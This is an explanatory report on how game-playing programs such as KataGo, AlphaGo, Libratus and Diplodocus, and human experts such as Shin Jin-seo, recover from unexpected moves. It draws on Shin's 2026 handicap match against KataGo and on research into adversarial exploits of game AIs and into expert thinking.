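The agent learned from wins and losses alone, by playing against its current self for seven days on four graphics processors. It then played on the public ladder for two months with its weights fixed. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won 69.6% of its games against the strongest group, people rated at least 100.

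Players had many chances to look for the agent's weaknesses, since every game is public and they could study its losses. Straka and colleagues followed its games against the two highest-rated humans until 20 September 2026, and it won 189 of 256 against one and 32 of 50 against the other. No opponent with at least ten rated games in the two months won more games than they lost, although one came close with 9 wins and 12 losses.

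There is no sign that the top two players discovered a reliable trick like the cyclic attack, which should have improved their results. The agent won 209 of 291 games against them (72%) during the two months and 12 of 15 afterwards, though the later sample is small.

Two features of the training may have helped. Each game has a new map, with mountains, neutral castles and starting points in different places, so the agent had to learn to play from many positions. The team also deployed an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training steps, instead of the latest weights. They expected the average to preserve responses to older opponents that the latest version no longer faced. The averaged version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, equivalent to winning about 59% of games against it. This shows that averaging made the agent stronger, but doesn't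 show that it made the agent harder to exploit.

Straka and colleagues report no test against an adversary trained to beat the agent. KataGo had played people for years before a program found the cyclic attack, so the agent's two months on a ladder cannot rule out a similar weakness. Training an adversary would take fairly little compute, because the agent itself took only 672 processor-hours and the team has released its code and a fast simulator.

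### Why re-solving works better in poker than in Go

Of these systems, Libratus has the best evidence that it can handle surprises. It can respond to a bet it had not planned for because it starts a new calculation from the actual amount. Programs that round bets also detected unusual ones, but then followed a plan for a different bet.

AlphaGo also started a new search after Lee Sedol's wedge and still chose the wrong reply, so recalculating is not enough by itself. Libratus could continue its calculation to the end of the hand, where the rules decide who wins. A Go search usually has to rely on its value network instead, so a new search can repeat the old one's error.

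Libratus also explored its opponent's options more thoroughly in training than Go programs, which rarely try moves with very low priors in self-play. In each simulated hand, one player tried every action in the abstraction, including those its current strategy would never choose. Brown and Sandholm's faster version sometimes skipped actions that had done very badly, but it kept returning to them.

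AlphaStar's league partly made up for this by training opponents, called exploiters, to look for moves that ordinary self-play would miss. This is more practical in a long video game than trying every action, but the exploiters may not find all the important moves. OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent had neither re-solving nor dedicated exploiters, and both still did very well against people. Broad training can therefore be enough for most human opponents, but nobody has measured how much either program would lose to the opponent best suited to beat it.

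Go programs cannot copy Libratus directly, because a Go game is far longer than the four betting rounds of a poker hand. A Go program could still solve part of a position exactly, such as a capturing race around one large group, and use the result in place of the value network's estimate. It would first need a way to detect which group to examine, and its own win probability may not help.

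## Do human experts recover from unexpected moves better than programs do?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost a game to KataGo after the program played an opening move he had never seen. Two days later he changed his opening and won, and he also won the next game. By contrast, a KataGo network that loses to a cyclic attack keeps losing to it until someone retrains the network. The match is only weak evidence that people cope better with surprise, because Shin started each game with a large lead and there were only three games.

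### The conditions of the match

Shin and KataGo met in a Seoul television studio on 17, 19 and 21 July for a match marking ten years since AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Shin took Black and had two handicap stones on the board before KataGo made the first move. Son, a reporter for the Korea JoongAng Daily, writes that this handicap is worth about 18 points and that the broadcast gave Black a 99% chance of winning at the start. That estimate is for a game between two copies of a program. Shin put his own chance at about 10%, according to Chosun Ilbo's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026).

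Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself, because he thought an even game was hopeless and three stones would make him the favourite. Before the organisers invited him, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two, he told reporters in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, but he had won more often once he began preparing. After the match, he said in Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026) that he had never won with two stones in preparation, even against a weaker KataGo with less time. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but by both accounts he had usually lost with two stones.

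Shin had five hours for each game, followed by a single overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, and Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that it could not calculate while Shin was thinking. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that it could calculate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation means a visit, that is well above the level at which researchers consider KataGo superhuman in normal play. Shin thought 20 seconds was enough for it to find the best move every time.

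### The surprise in game 1

KataGo began on the upper-left star point (the 4-4 point). According to Segye Ilbo's *신진서, 인공지능과 접바둑서 흑 불계패…2점 깔고도 역전 허용*, this was already different from KataGo's practice games. The reporter 박 writes in *두 점 깔고도 높았던 AI 장벽…신진서, 카타고와 제1국 불계패* that the move upset Shin's opening plan.

Shin blamed the next white stone. KataGo approached his upper-right corner from three spaces away, where people would normally play closer or extend along the right side. Hong Min-pyo, the head coach of South Korea's national team, was commentating and said he had never seen the move before. Some reports call it the second move and others the third, because it was KataGo's second move and the third of the game.

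Shin thought the approach might have lost KataGo about one point, which would have slightly increased his lead. But he told reporters that it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless", and Yangcheng Evening News reports that he felt like asking to restart the game.

KataGo probably did not play the move to startle him, since its standard search has no model of the person it is playing. When a program's estimated chance of winning is about 1% whatever it plays, that estimate gives little basis for choosing between sensible moves, so small differences in the predicted score or random variation in the search can decide which one it plays.

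### Where game 1 turned

The reports place the turning point anywhere from move 70 to move 112. Most of the differences disappear when the events are put in order:

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 70 | The game begins to tip against Shin |
| 76 | Shin's displayed chance of winning first falls below 99% |
| 90 | Shin makes an error, and his chance falls to between 80% and 90% |
| 102 | Shin tries to capture a large white group in the centre and fails |
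| 112 | The reversal is complete |

The figures for moves 76 and 90 come from the Yonhap news agency, cited in NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！開場勝率99％無用 賽後認第二手就嚇到*. Son places the reversal at Black's move 103, but Black's moves had even numbers in this game, so this is probably the attack that Segye Ilbo places at move 102. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* blames a mistake in the lower right, but in Son's account KataGo captured five stones there only after it had taken the lead.

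Shin lost most of his margin with move 90 and tried to win it back with move 102, which failed. Move 90 can therefore be called the decisive error and move 102 the losing move without contradiction.

Shin's position may have been getting worse before move 76. A lead of 18 points and a lead of 12 can both appear as 99%, so the displayed win probability would not have shown the first few points he lost. Yangcheng Evening News reports that his advantage shrank during the opening even though he made no mistakes. He had hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle game, which he thought would be enough to hold on.

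Shin played 43 moves between the surprise and his error at move 90, so, unlike Lee's wedge in AlphaGo's game 4, the approach did not cause an immediate blunder. It could have hurt him more slowly. Without his preparation he had to find more moves for himself, and each could lose a fraction of a point. The shock may also have affected his judgement. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he was unsettled partly because he believed no one could come back against an AI after falling behind.

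The attack at move 102 fits the second explanation, because he had planned to avoid fighting. He said later that he should have thought longer before starting it. He resigned after move 245 with 1 hour 50 minutes left on his clock.

### How Shin won games 2 and 3

박 writes that Shin played on for about half an hour in the lost position to study KataGo for the next game. Shin also could not resign freely, because the rules allowed it only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

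KataGo opened game 2 on the same star point. Shin replied on the star point in the lower right, where he had played a small knight's move in game 1. KataGo soon invaded that corner, and the two played a joseki (a standard corner sequence) that lasted until move 53 and settled about a quarter of the board in five minutes. Shin could have ended it sooner but chose a longer, more complex branch.

Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) identifies the sequence as the flying dagger, an opening that several Go programs used to misplay, while International Business Times Australia calls it the "AlphaGo joseki". Shin had memorised the moves, so he lost little ground while playing them, and they left KataGo less of the board in which to outplay him.

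Shin Jin-seo was seven or eight points ahead in the middle game when he cut through KataGo's stones in the centre. Korea JoongAng Daily gives the cut as move 102, which is also the number of the failed attack in game 1. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* gives it as move 160, which is more likely because International Business Times Australia also places the cut after move 150.

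Shin checked his clock before cutting and said he would not have cut if he had been short of time. KataGo's counterattack then lowered his displayed chance of winning to 89%, and for a while he thought he was losing. He calmed himself, worked out the position and won by 4.5 points. This is the best example in the match of recovery within a single game, although the cut was partly a misjudgement, because he did not know how far ahead he was and said he would have played more safely if he had.

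In game 3 KataGo began on a 3-4 point, one line closer to the edge than a star point. Shin had seen this often in practice and knew a reply that led to familiar games with a high win rate. He thought for 2 minutes 25 seconds and played a different reply. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, he explains that he wanted a new path, and that KataGo probably knew this one while he did not. He left his preparation in both games, but in game 3 he did so deliberately and liked the position he reached, so an unfamiliar opening alone does not explain his loss in game 1.

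Shin kept the rest of the game quiet. During a fight in the upper right, he knowingly accepted a small loss to avoid complications, according to the commentator Park Jung-sang in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. His displayed chance of winning never fell below 99% according to the Korean reports, or below 95% according to The Korea Times.

The final margins give a rough measure of how well he played. If the handicap was worth 18.5 points, he lost 14 points to KataGo over 145 moves in game 2, or about 0.10 per move. In game 3 he lost 7 points over 110 moves, or about 0.06 per move. In game 1 he lost about 0.39 per move, but many of those losses came after he could no longer win.

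### KataGo's play when behind

After game 3, Shin said AI's weakness seemed to be that it was too perfect: "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." A human opponent 18 points down would try something complicated and hope for a mistake. Shin had noticed in practice that KataGo kept playing what it rated as the best move, and built his defensive plan around this.

Suppose, for example, that KataGo has a 5% chance of beating Shin with quiet play and a 20% chance with a trick that he would answer wrongly one time in five. KataGo's search will still reject the trick once it finds the correct reply because, unlike the cyclic adversary's search, it does not predict its opponent's mistakes.

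KataGo's restraint is still an improvement on AlphaGo's desperate moves against Lee, which only made its position worse.

The match only partly supports Shin's view. KataGo's strange approach in game 1 worked much like a gamble, since it lost KataGo about a point but unsettled Shin for the rest of the game. Its aggressive play in game 2 also made him think he was losing.

A program's reputation adds to this pressure. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent assumes the AI has already worked out the answer. This is usually sensible, but it would be a mistake in a cyclic attack.

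### Lee Sedol's reply to move 37

Ten years earlier, AlphaGo had surprised Lee Sedol with move 37 of game 2. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

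Lee took 12 to 15 minutes to reply, depending on the account, which is at least a tenth of his two hours. He resigned after move 211 and said afterwards that he had never felt ahead in the game, so his defeat is poor evidence that the surprise damaged his play. Silver credits the position that developed from move 37 with winning the game. If he is right, Lee may have faced a strong move that he understood well enough but could not refute.

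Other experts also needed a long time to assess the move. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher, watched the game in the company's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. Baker paused as soon as he saw move 37 and said he would not expect it in a human game. The group recognised at once that the move was strange, but they could tell little from that about who was winning, and they spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo might be planning.

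It is also hard to tell what Lee changed before he won game 4. According to Michael Redmond, Lee kept to a plan that had been failing since game 2, and it worked when AlphaGo answered the wedge badly. Shin's new reply in the lower right is much clearer evidence that a player changed his approach because of a loss.

### Poker and Diplomacy players

The poker program Libratus repeatedly surprised professionals with the size of its bets. According to Noam Brown, one of its designers, it sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, whereas people rarely bet more than $150 into a pot of $100. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing.

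The professionals had plenty of help adapting, because Brown's team gave them a daily record of every hand Libratus had held, including cards that would normally stay hidden. They still lost by a wide margin after 20 days. Libratus was also adding responses to their bets during the match, so both sides had a chance to learn. Brown says large bets later became much more popular among top players, which suggests that people learned from the surprise, but too late to win the match.

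Dharna and colleagues also collected accounts from Diplomacy, a board game in which players control European powers before the First World War. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version that forbids talking, Meta's program Diplodocus tended to build fleets when it played Germany, normally a land power, and this left its border with France weak. Most people playing France noticed the unusual strategy but misjudged it. They never attacked, because they didn't consider a German navy a threat to them.

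Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta, had a similar experience. In one game Diplodocus moved into his territory, then supported his units with orders that had no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly open, and the program launched a crippling attack. He later borrowed some of its ideas, such as heading for defensible areas when under attack, and kept level with it for a long time in one tournament. He suspects that its German opening would improve his average result, but he still avoids it because he hates the thought of ruining a game he might otherwise do well in.

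These are recollections of people who helped develop the programs, so they show how experts can react but not how often they react that way.

### Research on expert players

Controlled experiments show that experts can get stuck on a familiar idea. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The players found the familiar mate and said they were looking for a shorter one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar one.

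The same researchers measured the size of this effect in *Inflexibility of experts* (2008). The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, although the strongest players were the least affected. The effect resembles that of a high prior in tree search. The study does not show how players respond to an opponent's unexpected move, because the puzzles did not include any.

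Extra time does help experts. A 2012 study by Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues compared the moves chess players preferred at first with the ones they chose after thinking. Both experts and weaker players improved significantly, on easy and hard problems. This suggests Shin was right to regret not thinking longer before his attack in game 1, though chess problems have a clear best move, and the players solving them hadn't just lost the benefit of a month's preparation.

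The effect of surprise is hard to separate from the difficulty of the position. In *Assessing Human Error against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used large collections of games to study mistakes in chess endings that computers have solved completely. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time available. Unexpected moves often lead to difficult positions, so players may make more mistakes after them even if the surprise itself has no effect.

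None of these studies separates the two effects. To do so, researchers could search professional games for moves that a network trained to predict human play gave a probability below 1 in 1,000. They could then match each resulting position with one that was equally difficult, and in which the game was equally close, but that arose from an expected move. If players lost more points over their next ten moves after the unexpected moves, with similar time on the clock, surprise itself would be the likely cause. Programs could play from the same positions for comparison.

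Researchers have better evidence about how experts adapt over years. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved significantly after programs became superhuman. Players also tried previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

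This describes a whole profession studying with programs, which is very different from one player recovering during a game, but it helps explain why Shin Jin-seo could compete at two stones. His moves match a program's recommendation 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to Yangcheng Evening News. Park thought that without ten years of such study, even three stones would have been too few.

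### People and programs on four measures

The table compares Shin's loss in game 1 with AlphaGo's loss to Lee and KataGo's losses to the original cyclic adversary.

| Measure | AlphaGo, game 4 | KataGo, cyclic attack | Shin, game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves until the trouble is noticed | Eight moves after its wrong reply | Often one move before the capture | Recognised the strange move at once; sensed that his lead had gone soon after move 90 |
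| Quality of the next moves | Missed the danger on three more turns, then made useless threats | Played elsewhere while it could still save the ring | Stayed at 99% until move 76, then made an error and a failed attack |
| Use of extra time | Usual time at move 79, longer at move 87 | Still lost 72% of games with ten million visits | Nearly two hours left unused |
| Change before the next game | Needed more training | None | New opening two days later |

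The first row may overstate people's advantage. Shin, Hong and Baker all recognised an odd move immediately, but a program has that information too, because it assigns an unexpected move a very low prior. The usual search doesn't use that information once the opponent has played the move. Recognising danger is harder for both. Shin could not see the falling win probability shown on the broadcast, and he attacked at move 102 without realising that the attack would fail. People have a clear advantage only where a program has a specific blind spot, such as when it misses that a ring is about to be captured and an amateur can see it.

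The two cases in the second row are too different to show whether humans or programs recover better. Shin held his lead for a long time after the surprise, but he was 18 points ahead and the move had lost KataGo a point. AlphaGo had to answer a difficult wedge immediately, and one wrong reply probably lost it the game.

People have more freedom to divide their time between moves. Shin could spend 2 minutes on one move and a few seconds on the next, whereas KataGo had at most 20 seconds for each, however difficult the position. Developers could easily let a program search longer after a move with a low prior, though this would do little to correct a blind spot in the value network. A person stuck on a familiar idea can similarly waste extra time.

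The largest difference is that human experts can learn from a loss before the next game. Shin studied a single loss and changed his opening within two days. KataGo also changed its first move in game 3, but a fixed network doesn't change after a result, so this was presumably ordinary variation. Retraining can repair a weakness, but old copies of the program will still have it. Programs can adapt too, as Libratus did when its designers had it fill gaps in its strategy overnight, but people don't usually run them that way.

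### The case against a human advantage

Three games are too few to give a useful estimate of Shin's chance of beating KataGo with two stones. Winning two of them is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any chance from about 9% to 99% per game. The wins are also weak evidence that his changes worked. If he had a 50% chance in every game and learned nothing from the first, he would still win both of the others a quarter of the time. Shin himself said that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently at this handicap.

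The famous cases are also a biased sample. Few people would remember Lee's wedge if AlphaGo had replied at L10 and won. The many unexpected moves that programs have answered correctly attract no attention.

Human experts can collapse too. Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and cried after the last game. NOWnews reports that Shin said his mindset nearly collapsed after game 1 and that giving up his natural style to play defensively was painful. A program carries no mood from one game to the next, so it at least starts each game as strong as before.

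Strong programs also cope well with most surprises in normal play. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, KataGo has dominated professionals who started with two handicap stones, and has often won even when they had three or four. Its opponents in those games must have played many moves that it rated unlikely. Most of these were probably worse than the moves it expected, and KataGo could catch up from far behind by answering them well. Shin told Seoul Shinmun that beating an AI in an even game would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

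The match also did not test how KataGo recovers from surprise. Shin won game 2 by settling part of the board early and game 3 by avoiding complications, and he never tried to lead the program into a position like those in the cyclic attack. KataGo lost both games after starting each about 18 points behind.
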